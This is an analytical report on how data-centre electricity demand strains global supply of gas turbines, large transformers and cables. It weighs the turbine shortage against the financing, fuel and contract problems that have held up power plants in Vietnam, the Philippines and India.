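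All of these calculations treat other buyers' orders as fixed. Without data centres, turbines would have been cheaper and some utilities would have ordered more, so the table somewhat understates how much other buyers would have ordered if they had not been crowded out.

Without the 20% that came directly from data centres, GE Vernova's mid-2026 queue would have been 93 GW. Under its production plan, the company would have cleared that queue by about April 2030, some nine months earlier than with those orders. Removing 40% would have shortened the queue by about a year and a half. Both estimates assume that the company would have expanded its factories just as fast without data-centre customers, which is doubtful. Slower expansion would have reduced the time saved.

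### Data centres that generate their own power

Most data centres still rely on the grid. The IEA estimates that a data centre generating all its own power needs spare turbine capacity equal to 30% to 70% of its load.

A grid also needs spare generators, but its users share them. A breakdown at one of its hundreds of power stations matters less, and customers don't all reach their peak at once. American grids typically aim for total capacity about 15% above peak demand. Supplying 10 GW of data centres through the grid might therefore take 11.5 GW of new gas plant, or less where the grid has capacity to spare or can add solar power and batteries. Supplying them entirely from on-site turbines would take 13 to 17 GW. The upper figure is about a quarter of the turbine capacity the world's factories can make in a year.

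American politicians nevertheless have a good reason to favour on-site power. When a utility builds plants and lines for a data centre, it usually recovers some of the cost from its other customers. If the data centre closes early or uses less power than promised, households may go on paying for equipment that nobody needs. Making the data centre bring its own power protects them. But it also uses more turbines for each gigawatt of computing, so buyers elsewhere, who have no vote in that state, wait longer or pay more. These effects are spread across many countries, which makes them harder to see than a saving on a local electricity bill.

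How much of that cost falls on utilities in poorer countries depends on which machines data centres use. For now they tend to use small turbines, and sometimes piston engines or fuel cells. In October 2025 Strazik predicted that heavy-duty turbines would become the preferred choice in the 2030s because they produce cheaper electricity, according to Utility Dive. If he is right, data centres will increasingly order the same models as utilities in growing industrial economies.

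Data centres may also appeal to turbine makers because they buy other equipment. Turbomachinery Magazine reported that GE Vernova earns roughly $300 million for each gigawatt of data centre capacity it serves, and expects that to double or triple as it adds new electrical products. One order in early 2026 combined turbines, a substation and a system for managing the site's power. Utilities buy substations too, but those that must tender each purchase separately can't offer a manufacturer the same package.

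### Why manufacturers expand slowly

Despite a five-year queue and prices up by half, GE Vernova has mostly added machines to its existing factories instead of building new ones. It had installed about 325 machines by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Strazik said much of the extra capacity needed for 30 GW a year would also fit on existing sites. Expanding this way is quicker, cheaper and easier to stop than building a factory.

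Turbine makers remember GE's losses after it bet on the last gas boom, and they spent much of the past decade with more factory capacity than orders, as Turbomachinery Magazine noted. A new factory needs many years of sales to pay for itself, and orders could dry up before then if AI spending slumps or batteries take over more of gas plants' work. Non-refundable reservations protect a manufacturer only for the few years they cover.

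Strazik says an "electricity investment super cycle" is in its early stages, but his company's spending suggests less certainty. It returned about $1.4 billion to shareholders in the first quarter of 2026, twice the roughly $700 million it spent on research, factories and equipment across all its businesses. Siemens Energy more than doubled its profit margin to 12.4% in its 2026 financial year and announced up to €9 billion in additional share buybacks, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Both companies had the money to expand faster.

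That caution makes sense for shareholders, who lose more from an idle factory than from a long queue, but some of the harm falls on utilities in poorer countries. Manufacturers do still adjust their plans to demand. In April 2026 GE Vernova was aiming for 24 GW a year, and by July it had added the 30 GW target for 2030. The extra 6 GW a year would be about a tenth of the world's present manufacturing capacity, but it would come too late for plants that need a turbine before the end of the decade.

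### What smaller, aircraft-derived and used turbines add

Other manufacturers are taking some of the orders that the three largest can't fill quickly. Besides Ansaldo Energia, South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has become a serious competitor, and a ServerNews headline reported that it had overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders in the United States. A fourth or fifth bidder could give a utility in a poorer country an earlier delivery slot. But these companies also need hot-section castings, so their new assembly lines may add less to world output than their orders would require. If American buyers reserve these companies' slots too, other buyers will benefit even less.

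Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They are light, start within minutes and can arrive at a site nearly complete. GE Vernova sold 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 heavy-duty turbines. At an assumed 40 MW each, the 61 units total 2.4 GW, only about a fifth of the company's firm orders for the quarter. They also generate less electricity from the same fuel than a large combined-cycle plant, so they are expensive to run day and night on imported gas. A poorer country might still choose them for emergencies or for an isolated grid, and it would then be competing directly with data centres for them.

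Owners can also upgrade their existing turbines with new blades and controls, which can raise output and cut fuel use. This avoids the queue for new turbines, though the parts may come from the same busy foundries. GE Vernova has reported strong demand for upgrades.

Buying a used turbine avoids the wait for a new one, but it doesn't add to the number of turbines in the world. If the seller's plant was idle for lack of fuel or customers, the sale puts unused equipment to work and earns the seller some money. If the plant was running, the seller's grid loses power that it may not be able to replace for five years. A data-centre developer who bought a working plant in a poorer country and shipped it to the United States would directly reduce that country's electricity supply.

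Grid frequency limits which countries could supply used turbines to the United States. Large turbines from Mexico, Brazil or the Philippines would suit the American grid, which also runs at 60 hertz, but those from Nigeria or Pakistan would not. Turbines derived from aircraft engines are easier to move, since many can work at either frequency with a gearbox or a modest conversion. Their resale value therefore depends more on American demand, which may raise the price that utilities in poorer countries pay for used ones, even if no turbines leave those countries.

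## Has the turbine shortage delayed power plants in poorer countries?

The shortage has probably delayed few plants so far, because the developers of most late plants weren't ready to order turbines. In Vietnam and the Philippines, where the evidence is most detailed, developers mostly lacked loans, affordable fuel or a contract to sell their power. But the shortage has made gas plants more expensive, and it may delay more of them in the early 2030s.

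These plants would serve growing industrial economies. Nearly every home in Vietnam already has electricity, and the country needs new power stations mainly to supply its factories and rising household use.

### What IEEFA counted

In an October 2025 study for IEEFA, Sam Reynolds listed the gas plants proposed in Vietnam and the Philippines and looked for announcements of turbine contracts to see which had turbines on order. Reynolds did not count preliminary agreements. GE signed such agreements for three Vietnamese projects in 2020, for example, but all three were still at an early stage five years later.

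IEEFA judged that 25.2 GW of the capacity in Vietnam's 2030 government targets is unlikely to be ready by then. It calculated this figure by subtracting the plants already running and those likely to have turbines from the targets.

| Vietnam (GW) | Imported LNG | Domestic gas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target for 2030 | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Already running | 1.6 | 8.3 |
| Turbines probably secured | 1.2 | 1.1 |
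| Unlikely by 2030 | 19.7 | 5.5 |

The two plants with turbines were Hiep Phuoc, an LNG plant with three Siemens machines, and O Mon IV, which will burn domestic gas in PetroVietnam's two Mitsubishi machines. Both plants still lacked contracts they needed to complete their financing. In the Philippines, IEEFA found no sign of a turbine order for any of the 10.7 GW of proposed plants, and expected none of them to open by 2030.

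The 25.2 GW is a forecast of how far Vietnam will miss its targets for all reasons combined, so it doesn't measure the effect of the turbine shortage. It also depends on which target IEEFA chose. *Surging demand for gas turbines tightens supply chains, extends lead times* (Bach Quang, 2025) gives the government's goal for domestic gas as a range of 10.9 to 14.9 GW. IEEFA used the top of that range, and using the bottom would reduce the forecast shortfall to 21.2 GW. Another 3.75 GW of the proposed domestic plants couldn't use turbines until the Blue Whale gas field is developed.

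Developers may also have reserved turbines without announcing it. But a second count, based partly on asking developers directly, found even fewer orders. Bloomberg journalist Stephen Stapczynski surveyed every developer of a planned gas plant in Vietnam and found only one plant with a turbine, he says in the podcast transcript *Gas Turbine Shortage Is Forcing Companies Back to Coal* (Rathi, Stapczynski and Boyd).

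IEEFA advocates a shift to renewable energy, so it has a reason to stress anything that makes gas look difficult. Reynolds said the shortage made the case for renewables in the two countries "even clearer", according to Argus Media's *Philippines, Vietnam face gas turbine shortage* (2025). IEEFA's study, however, describes the shortage as adding to a long list of legal and financial problems.

### Why the turbine order comes late

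A private developer usually borrows most of the cost of a large gas plant, and the lenders rely on the plant's income for repayment. They therefore want to know who will buy the electricity, at what price and for how long. The developer normally needs a power purchase agreement with a utility and a matching fuel contract before the banks commit their loans. The developer can then pay for turbines and construction.

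Vietnam's LNG power projects have mostly stalled over the power contract. The state utility, Electricity of Vietnam (EVN), has to buy only 65% of a plant's average output, for at most ten years. Lenders have historically wanted 80 to 90% for 15 to 20 years, according to Dialogue Earth's *Vietnam’s gas projects stall amid investor claims of unbankability*. EVN's obligation therefore equals at most 6.5 years of average output, compared with the 12 to 18 years lenders have wanted.

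| Terms | Guaranteed sales, in years of full average output |
| --- | --- |
| Current law: 65% for 10 years | 6.5 |
| Ministry's proposal: 75% for 15 years | 11.25 |
| Lenders' usual minimum: 80% for 15 years | 12 |
| Lenders' usual maximum: 90% for 20 years | 18 |

Lenders also want protection against exchange-rate losses, because the plant earns Vietnamese dong but pays for LNG in dollars. One investor quoted by IEEFA said "investing in these projects feels like entering a trap".

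The government has a reason to resist. Its grid operator calculated that a guarantee of 80% or more would force EVN to buy LNG power even when cheaper power was available. Vietnam caps the price of LNG power at about 13 cents per kWh and that of solar power at 3 to 7 cents. A contract that satisfied the banks would shift much of the risk to EVN and, in the end, to its customers. EVN can't easily absorb such costs, as it had accumulated losses of about $1.7 billion by the end of 2024.

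A developer without a power contract can hardly afford to reserve a turbine. A 1,500 MW plant typically needs two large ones, so reserving them at $25 million each would cost $50 million, or about 2% of a $2.2 billion project. A buyer who is sure to build can bear that. But if only one in four projects without a contract got its loans, the other three would lose their fees, a total of $150 million for every plant completed, or nearly 7% of its cost. The owners have to risk their own money because the banks haven't yet agreed to lend.

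Waiting to order a turbine is also risky, because EVN's purchase guarantee covers only plants that start operating before January 2031. If delivery takes around five years, a turbine ordered in December 2026 would arrive too late. A developer may therefore be stuck, unable to order a turbine without a power contract but needing the turbine early to qualify for one.

### What held up the Vietnamese and Philippine plants

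Thai Binh, a 1,500 MW LNG plant in northern Vietnam, is the clearest case of a developer blaming the shortage. In 2025 its owners, who include Tokyo Gas, asked the government to extend their deadline from January 2031 to January 2033 if turbines remained scarce. They blamed the scarcity on a surge of gas power projects in the Middle East and the United States. But they couldn't sign a turbine contract because they hadn't settled their loans, according to Hai Yen (2025) in *Investors seek 2-year delay for $2.56 bln LNG power project*. The trade ministry refused the extension.

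The owners had a motive to blame turbines, since a worldwide shortage was a better excuse for missing a deadline than their own unfinished financing. But the shortage may well have added to the delay, because even if they had completed the loans that month, they would still have joined a long queue for turbines. A year later, the developer also still had only 37 of the 64 hectares it needed onshore, according to Báo Đầu tư's *Trong hơn 20.000 MW điện LNG, chỉ một dự án* (2026).

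The Hiep Phuoc plant may have had turbines lined up for more than six years before it had a buyer for its electricity. IEEFA's evidence for the plant's Siemens turbines is a report from November 2019, but the plant got its power contract only in March 2026. By October 2026 workers had finished about 60% of the construction and about 20% of the machinery installation, Báo Đầu tư reported, and the plant was due to open in 2028. Some of the main equipment had reached the site. Most of the rest was finished but still needed bank documents before it could be imported.

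Competitive tenders haven't solved the problem of finding buyers for power from new gas plants in the Philippines. Distribution companies there must choose the cheapest bidder, and by late 2025 only one new LNG plant had won such a contract. At Pagbilao, an Australian company planned to open a 650 MW plant in 2011. Two Siemens turbines reached the site in 2014, but the plant never found a customer, and IEEFA assumes its owner has abandoned it.

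Fuel costs stopped Vietnam's largest project, a 4.8 GW LNG plant at Hai Phong. The conglomerate Vingroup broke ground on it in September 2025, but six months later proposed building renewables and batteries instead. It cited high gas prices after war disrupted LNG shipping, and the $3.5 to $3.8 billion in foreign currency that the plant's fuel would cost each year. IEEFA had found no announcement of a turbine order for the plant, but Vingroup's reported reasons did not include trouble getting turbines.

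| Plant | Turbines | Other obstacles | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiep Phuoc, Vietnam | Siemens, apparently since 2019 | No power contract until March 2026 | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| Thai Binh, Vietnam | None ordered by October 2025 | Loans, land | Ground broken, much of the site not yet cleared |
| Quang Ninh, Vietnam | Main contractor not yet chosen | Power contract, LNG supply, loans | Still preparing in October 2026 |
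| Hai Phong, Vietnam | None announced | Cost of imported fuel | Developer proposed dropping LNG in 2026 |
| Pagbilao, Philippines | Two delivered in 2014 | No customer for the power | Apparently abandoned |

Doubts about Vietnam's timetable also predate the turbine explanation. In September 2024 the trade ministry warned that most LNG plants would struggle to open by 2030, S&P Global reported. That December an official overseeing energy projects said most could meet the date only if they completed their power contracts, gas contracts and loans by 2026, according to Offshore Energy's *PM wants Vietnam’s first LNG power plants online by June*. In August 2026 most were still working on procedures, finance and power contracts, Xuân Phong (2026) reported in *Loạt dự án điện LNG mắc kẹt*.

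Other kinds of power project in Vietnam are also late. Only around 4% of the generation projects in the national plan are operating, and about 42% have yet to receive investment approval, according to Enerdata's *Vietnam adjusts its power development plan to reduce shortages risks* (2026). LNG makes up only about a tenth of the capacity planned for 2030, and most of the rest needs no gas turbine. Delays on that scale point to problems with approvals, land and contracts across the power sector.

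The turbine shortage has still done some harm. *Global gas turbine shortages are disrupting Southeast Asia’s LNG buildout* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that Philippine energy secretary Sharon Garin named it as an obstacle to the country's LNG plans. A developer recently cancelled a $1.5 billion LNG complex at Batangas. Industry experts told Dialogue Earth that turbine makers don't give priority to Vietnam, a late entrant with a record of changing its policies. In November 2025, Siemens Energy told EVN that lead times were growing and that demand was rising fastest where data centres were multiplying. Manufacturers benefit when customers hurry to order, but this warning was consistent with the order books.

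IEEFA also found that Mitsubishi's turbine orders from Asia had fallen while those from the Americas and the Middle East had jumped. Richer buyers may have been displacing Asian ones, or Asian projects may not have been ready. The Vietnamese cases suggest that readiness was the bigger problem for plants due by 2030, but competition from richer buyers may matter more for the next group. Vietnam's plan includes 10.7 GW of LNG plants for 2031 to 2035. Manufacturers advise developers to plan seven to eight years ahead, so the developer of a plant due in 2033 should already be arranging its turbines.

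### Buyers who did get turbines

Two more Vietnamese plants have secured turbines since IEEFA's study. One is Quang Trach II, a plant of about 1.6 GW that the companies expect to open by 2030. In June 2026 GE Vernova announced that EVN had ordered two of its large, efficient turbines for the plant, according to Power Online's *GE Vernova Secures H-Class Equipment Order For EVN's Quang Trach II* (2026). Eight months earlier, IEEFA had found no turbines secured for it.

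EVN could move faster than private developers partly because it owns the plant and is the country's main buyer of electricity. It had also signed a gas supply contract in April. The turbines must arrive well before the plant opens, so EVN should wait less than four years for them, unless it had quietly reserved them earlier.

On November 20, 2026, the Vietnamese company Trungnam signed a contract for two turbines from Ansaldo Energia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Trungnam and Ansaldo Energia ink deal to supply gas turbines* (2026). The turbines are for Ca Na, a 1,500 MW plant that had no investor when IEEFA made its count. Trungnam wants to open it in 2030, according to LNG Industry's *Trungnam to supply gas turbine for Ca Na LNG project* (2026).

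If both plants open on time, IEEFA's forecast LNG shortfall would fall from 19.7 GW to about 16.7 GW. But Vietnam's trade minister said in October that, of 18 LNG projects totalling more than 20 GW, only Hiep Phuoc was likely to meet its schedule. Still, the two orders suggest that a Vietnamese buyer whose project is ready can get turbines for around 2030, though at a high price.

### Cases outside Southeast Asia

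In India, price seems to have mattered more than waiting. The government wants gas to supply 15% of the country's energy by 2030, about double its present share. When Stapczynski asked utilities at a conference in February 2025 whether they would build gas plants, they said they couldn't afford to, and that coal or sometimes renewables made more sense. They cited the cost of the plants as well as the gas. These utilities never ordered turbines, so a list of delayed projects would omit them. It is hard to know how many would have built gas plants at the old turbine price, because India already has more than 20 GW of gas plants that run little for lack of affordable fuel.

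Bangladesh has more power stations than it needs at peak times but often can't fuel them. The loss of LNG in 2026 made this worse. For years, Nigeria's grid has delivered only around 4 to 5 GW, less than half its power stations' rated capacity, because of gas shortages, weak transmission lines and unpaid bills. New turbines would do little for either country until those problems ease.

By contrast, GE Vernova signed agreements in early 2026 in countries including Brazil and Mexico. Both are larger and richer than most of the countries where projects have stalled, and their developers were ready to commit. The turbine shortage probably does the most harm to buyers between these two groups, who have fuel and customers but too little money to reserve a production slot early.

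### What countries did instead

Vietnam is turning back to coal. In October 2026 the trade ministry asked for views on replacing delayed LNG plants in the north with other coal or gas plants, according to Dân trí's *Loạt dự án điện LNG nguy cơ trễ hẹn* (2026). Eco-Business' *Nuclear, LNG delays send Vietnam back to coal* reports that a draft revision of the national plan would add coal and reduce LNG, and puts the new supply needed by 2030 at 116 GW. The government is worried about shortages in the industrial north, where power stations and transmission lines are behind schedule, according to Viet Nam News' *Government pushes coal-fired power to meet rising electricity demand* (2026).

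The turbine shortage only partly explains that return to coal, since contracts and fuel costs did more to delay the LNG plants. The return still matters for emissions, because coal emits about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas for the same electricity, and a coal plant built now may run for decades.

Vietnam could add solar power much faster than gas power. Generous guaranteed prices raised its solar capacity from 86 MW in 2018 to 16.5 GW by the end of 2020. The boom also strained the finances of the utility, EVN, which may be one reason it is now so unwilling to promise payments to LNG plants. For power after dark, the government wants 10 to 16.3 GW of batteries by 2030, but the country had less than 0.1 GW in April 2026. Battery developers face unfinished safety rules, conflicting pricing rules and banks that are new to the technology. Switching away from gas would avoid the wait for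 turbines, but developers would still struggle to get contracts that lenders will accept.

The Philippines has moved further towards renewables. A 2025 auction awarded contracts for 9.4 GW, nearly as much as all the proposed gas plants combined, although solar panels produce far less energy over a year than gas plants of the same capacity can. Developers are also building a 3.5 GW solar project with batteries, and IEEFA expected its first 1.5 GW in 2026.

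### Other manufacturers and smaller turbines

Ca Na will test whether buyers can avoid the three largest manufacturers. Ansaldo's GT36 is in the same class as their most efficient turbines, and Shanghai Electric, which owns 40% of Ansaldo, has signed a preliminary agreement to supply other equipment. But Ansaldo has lost money on the GT36, and buyers would have to agree new terms for warranties and decades of maintenance with an unfamiliar maker. South Korea's Doosan is marketing its turbines in the Philippines, while China's makers are still some way behind on the largest models.

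A buyer could also choose an older, smaller model, which may have a shorter wait. Combined-cycle plants with the newest turbines turn 62 to 65% of the fuel's energy into electricity, compared with 57 to 60% for the previous class. At the midpoints of these ranges, the older class burns about 8.5% more gas per kWh (63.5 / 58.5 ≈ 1.085). If LNG costs $12 per million British thermal units, this raises fuel costs from about 6.4 to 7.0 cents per kWh.

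That's a modest penalty if the alternative is several years without the plant, though it lasts for the plant's life and grows when gas prices rise. Hiep Phuoc, the only Vietnamese project likely to stay on schedule, uses turbines of this older class.

### Pooled orders and guaranteed deposits

A government could reserve turbines for several projects at once and give them to whichever are ready first. Suppose eight similar plants each have a 50% chance of getting their loans in time. If each plant reserves its own turbines, on average half of the reservation fees are wasted. If the government reserves a shared pool of three sets, each enough for one plant, some go unused only when fewer than three projects are ready. The chances of zero, one and two being ready are 1/256, 8/256 and 28/256, so the average number of unused sets is (3 × 1 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 28) / 256, or 0.18, which wastes only about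 6% of the fees.

This overstates the benefit for Vietnam, because the projects depend on the same utility and similar contract terms and may all fail together. The plants would also need to accept the same turbine model. Still, Duke Energy's order for up to 11 turbines shows that manufacturers welcome bulk buyers, and EVN or PetroVietnam could probably buy in bulk too.

A development bank could instead guarantee the deposit, repaying the developer if the project fails. This might cost little while turbines are scarce, because the bank could try to sell the unused slot. Rathi and colleagues reported that buyers traded slots during the boom of 2000 and have begun to do so again. But in a slump, many projects would fail just as the slots lost their value. Many development banks also restrict lending for fossil fuels. Neither a pool nor a guarantee would help a plant like Pagbilao, which had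 turbines but no customer.

### Moving idle machines

Turbines left idle in one country could be used in another. India's Reliance Power bought equipment for a large gas plant in Andhra Pradesh that stood idle for lack of fuel, and later moved one set of the equipment to a new plant at Meghnaghat in Bangladesh. This avoided the wait for a factory slot, though Bangladesh then had to find gas for the plant.

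The supply of such machines is limited, and each needs inspection, a suitable site and usually new parts. The machines at Pagbilao would be natural candidates if they are still there and in good condition, but American developers could also bid for them.

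## Are poorer countries losing out on transformers and cables?

Growing industrial economies are paying more for large transformers and waiting longer for them, but data centres are only one of several causes. In India, where the evidence is best, the government made the shortage worse by restricting Chinese manufacturers. Programmes that connect households for the first time mostly buy small transformers, which many more factories can make. Higher prices probably affect these programmes more than long waits do.

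### Large and small transformers

A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil makes the core's magnetism reverse many times a second, and this drives a current in the second coil. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns, it delivers a tenth of the voltage and about ten times the current. Manufacturers rate transformers in volt-amperes, which are roughly equal to watts, so a 100 megavolt-ampere (MVA) transformer can carry about 100 MW.

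A village needs about a thousandth of that. In the World Bank's *Distribution Transformer for National Electrification Project* (2019), for example, Myanmar's electricity ministry sought transformers of 0.05 and 0.1 MVA, which lower 11,000 volts to 400.

| Type | Typical capacity (MVA) | Where it goes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small distribution transformer | 0.025 to 0.5 | Villages and streets |
| Mid-sized transformer | 1 to 5 | Factories, data-centre halls |
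| Substation transformer | 5 to 100 | Towns, large factories |
| Large power transformer | 100 or more | Power stations, transmission grids, data-centre campuses |

Few factories can make large transformers. They need cranes that lift hundreds of tonnes, ovens that dry the insulation, halls for testing at very high voltage, and skilled workers who wind the coils largely by hand. Dozens of countries, including many poorer ones, make small transformers on production lines, but a workshop that makes village units can't switch to 400,000-volt ones.

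Makers of large and small transformers therefore compete mainly for materials. Both need copper or aluminium wire, insulation and grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals make the core easy to magnetise. Only a few companies make the best grades of this steel, and some of them also make the steel for electric-car motors. Makers of small transformers have more alternatives. Many use aluminium wire, and some use cores of amorphous metal, an alloy cooled too fast to form crystals.

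Data centres need few transformers compared with villages, but each contains far more metal. American hyperscale sites will need 9,395 pad-mounted transformers (steel boxes on concrete bases) in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025, according to SolarQuarter's *Wood Mackenzie Report Shows Rapid Surge in US Data Centre Power Infrastructure* (2026). If each has a capacity of 2.5 MVA, 25 times that of a 0.1 MVA village unit, it would contain about 11 times as much metal (25^0.75 ≈ 11.2), because doubling every dimension of a transformer raises its capacity about 16 times but its weight only 8 times. The 9,395 units would then contain as much steel and wire as roughly 105,000 village transformers.

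India installed about 696,000 distribution transformers between 2014 and March 2026, or 58,000 a year, according to Power Line's *Demand Surge* (2026). That count probably covers only government programmes, so the real total is higher.

### Waits and prices

The IEA surveyed leading companies in the industry for *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025). They reported waits of up to four years for large power transformers, two to three years for cables, and more than five years for some direct-current cables. Average waits for large transformers and cables had almost doubled since 2021. After inflation, transformer prices had risen by about 75% since 2019 and cable prices had nearly doubled.

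The IEA's April 2026 figure of two to three years for transformers doesn't mean that waits had fallen, because it is an average that appears to cover transformers in general, whereas the earlier figure of four years was the longest wait for large units. The IEA's figure also comes from a 2025 Wood Mackenzie study, so it is hardly newer than the survey.

Waits for mid-sized transformers seem to have eased. McKinsey's *Charging ahead* found that lead times peaked in 2023, and that those for medium-voltage transformers fell from 18 to 24 months that year to 14 to 16 months in 2024. The largest units are still scarce. In January 2026, the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, put waits at up to 40 months, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). In May, analysts at the consultancy PwC put waits for high-capacity units in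 the United States at up to four years, pv magazine (2026) reported.

The cable figures matter less to most poorer countries because they cover transmission cables, and offshore wind farms are among the main buyers of undersea cables. Most long-distance lines in poorer countries are bare aluminium wires hung from towers, and village lines are lighter wires on poles. The figures matter more to island nations such as Indonesia and the Philippines, which need undersea cables to link their grids.

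Small transformers have also become much more expensive. McKinsey puts the increase since 2019 at up to 77% for power transformers and up to 98% for distribution transformers, depending on the specifications. Steel and copper make up much of a small transformer's price, so cheaper labour and simpler factories don't protect buyers from the cost of those metals.

Switchgear prices have risen too. In the United States, circuit breakers cost 85% more in 2025 than in 2019, and other switchgear 47% more, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). In India, the price of a typical large transformer rose from 140 million to almost 300 million rupees in seven years, and the price of one bay of gas-insulated switchgear rose from 60 million to 150 million. R. K. Tyagi, then chairman of the state transmission company POWERGRID, gave these figures in Mercom India's *Supply Chain Shortages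 and Inflation Delay Power Transmission Projects* (2025). If inflation averaged 5% a year, the transformer's price rose about 50% in real terms and the switchgear's about 80%.

### How much of the demand comes from data centres?

Data centres probably account for less than a tenth of world spending on grid equipment today, but their share is rising quickly. Wood Mackenzie expects the American market for data-centre electrical equipment to grow from $20 billion to $65 billion by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). S&P Global expects the world market for grid components to be about $350 billion in 2030, so the American data-centre market would equal about 19% of it. If the grid market is now about $280 billion, today's share is about 7%.

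These shares are rough, with errors in both directions. The American figures include panel boards and other equipment inside the building, which no utility would buy. But they leave out data centres in other countries, and probably the transformers that utilities install elsewhere on the grid to supply data centres.

A second estimate, based on capacity, includes those indirect purchases. Data centres' consumption grew by 70 TWh in 2025, an average of 8 GW. Running at 60% of full load, new data centres would need 13 GW of capacity to use that much. Mercom India's *Clean Energy Expansion Spurs Transmission Manufacturing Demand* reports Tyagi's forecast that 260 GW of new power stations in India will need about 750,000 MVA of transformers, or 2.9 MVA per MW. A data centre's own substation, with a full set of spares, might add 2 MVA per MW. Together, these ratios imply about 65,000 MVA for the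 13 GW added worldwide, a little under 60% of the 113,013 MVA of large substation capacity that India alone added in the year to March 2026.

The IEA expects companies to be adding around 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. If cooling brings this to 25 GW, the same method suggests AI could add about 120,000 MVA a year to world demand for large transformers, roughly as much as India needs.

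Other buyers had created a shortage before the AI boom. Waits peaked in 2023, a year after ChatGPT's launch and before most of the AI data centres now in operation had opened. New power stations also seem to have driven demand more than new users did. pv magazine reported that American demand for the transformers that connect generators to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116% for substation transformers. Every wind or solar farm needs its own connection, and the American national laboratory NLR estimates that wind and solar could need about 2 million MVA of these transformers.

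Grid renewal and electric vehicles matter more for small transformers. More than half of the distribution transformers in the United States are over 30 years old, according to EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (2025), and many will soon need replacing. Electric cars add to the load on these transformers because they charge mostly on local lines. But over the rest of this decade, American data centres will consume eight times as much electricity as electric vehicles, according to tED magazine's *US Data Center Electrical Equipment Market Surges*. Under accelerated growth, data centres could take up to 40% of the country's electrical equipment market by 2030, compared with just under 2% in 2020.

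### India's shortage

POWERGRID runs more than half of India's transmission network, yet at most two suppliers bid for each of its equipment tenders. Tyagi said suppliers could dictate their prices, and that the company had begun buying transformers in advance, enough for two or three projects.

Tyagi estimates that India needs about 150,000 MVA of new transformers a year but has a supply of 100,000 to 130,000 MVA, a shortfall of 13 to 33%. An Indian official gave Ohri and Singh a higher figure of roughly 40% over three years for transformers and reactors, which are coils that steady the voltage on long lines (*India eases curbs on Chinese equipment imports for power, coal*). So far India has done better than either estimate suggests. Power Line reported that the country added 113,013 MVA of substation capacity, 90% of the year's target.

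Renewable energy accounts for far more of India's demand for transformers and cables than data centres do. India had about 158 GW of renewable capacity under construction in March 2026, while its data centre capacity totalled just over 1.5 GW in 2025. Developers can build a solar or wind project in 11 to 15 months, but POWERGRID's large transformers take 15 to 24 months to make, according to *Strategic acquisition of transformers and reactors* (Das, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

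The Indian government's own rules also reduced supply. After a deadly border clash in 2020, it required Chinese bidders to obtain political and security clearance for state contracts, which largely shut them out. In June 2026 it exempted four Chinese-owned companies from registration for two years, according to T&D India's *Exemption from procurement guidelines granted to four Chinese electrical equipment manufacturers*. All four have factories in India, but the country's main buyer of large transformers had been largely unable to buy from them during a severe shortage.

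The equipment shortage has delayed some Indian projects, but problems with land and permits seem to have delayed more. A quarter of the transmission projects due by March 2027 are more than a year late, according to Ember's *Transmission gaps are beginning to constrain India's rapid renewables integration* (2026). In PV Tech's *India requires major transmission buildout as renewable energy curtailment reaches 33%*, an analyst at the rating agency ICRA blamed difficulties with land, rights of way and approvals. Tyagi said, for example, that a dispute over one tower can block a 1,000 km line with 3,000 towers.

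By contrast, the head of the Indian engineering contractor Hartek told Mercom India that slow equipment deliveries were now the main cause of delays. Both explanations could be true for different projects. A transmission line takes three to four years to build, so a transformer with a two-year wait should arrive in time if the buyer orders it promptly. A solar farm takes much less time to build, so its panels may be ready before the transformer needed to connect them arrives. Megaproject reported that the Indian solar company Waaree bought a transformer maker because shortages were delaying renewable projects.

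The shortage may also delay future transmission lines. India awarded 16 transmission schemes in the year to March 2026, down from 45 the year before. The trade-promotion body IBEF relayed an analysis that attributed the drop to temporary limits on construction and manufacturing capacity.

### Where exporters are sending their transformers

American utilities routinely import transformers because domestic factories can't keep up with demand, according to Wood Mackenzie. It put the American shortfall in 2025 at 30% of demand for power transformers and 10% for distribution transformers. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) gives the same percentages as world figures, which probably overstates the shortage elsewhere.

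China makes about 60% of the world's transformers. Its exports rose by 36% in 2025 to 64.6 billion yuan ($8.9 billion), while the average price per unit rose by about a third, Pan reported. The number of units therefore grew by only about 2% (1.36 / 1.33 ≈ 1.02), and nearly all of the growth came from higher prices and larger units. Exports in the first ten months of 2026 were 64.2 billion yuan, up 23%, according to 央视新闻's *中国电力装备提质出海 特种变压器海外订单迎井喷增长* (2026). Many orders for data-centre transformers now extend into 2027 or beyond.

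Most of China's power-equipment exports still go to countries other than the United States. The American share fell from 8.3% in 2023 to 6.3% in 2025, while Saudi Arabia's rose from 1.3% to 5.3%, according to Caixin's *China's Power Equipment Exports Jump 26% as Emerging Markets Ramp Up Grid* (2026). Emerging economies' spending on grids drove the growth in exports. Saudi Arabia is a rich country, but Pan also names South-East Asia and Africa among the main destinations for Chinese transformers.

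Trade barriers may help poorer buyers. Caixin's *China's Power Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) reports that certification rules and geopolitics make it hard for Chinese manufacturers to enter the most advanced markets. That leaves them more capacity for other countries. Chinese manufacturers can also deliver sooner. Power Peak Digest reported that one of them, JSHP, had delivered medium-sized transformers to the United States in six months and 765,000-volt ones in a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years. A utility in Africa or Asia that accepts Chinese equipment may therefore avoid the longest waits. If the United States relaxed its barriers, American buyers would compete for more of this capacity.

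South Korean makers have committed themselves more heavily to the American market. HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung both export large transformers to the United States and have factories there. Some of this output might otherwise have gone to Asia or the Middle East, but Korean makers' prices and specifications suit richer utilities anyway. Turkish makers sell to Europe and the United States as well as to poorer neighbours. Growing sales to rich countries by Korean or Turkish makers would not by themselves prove that poorer customers had gone without.

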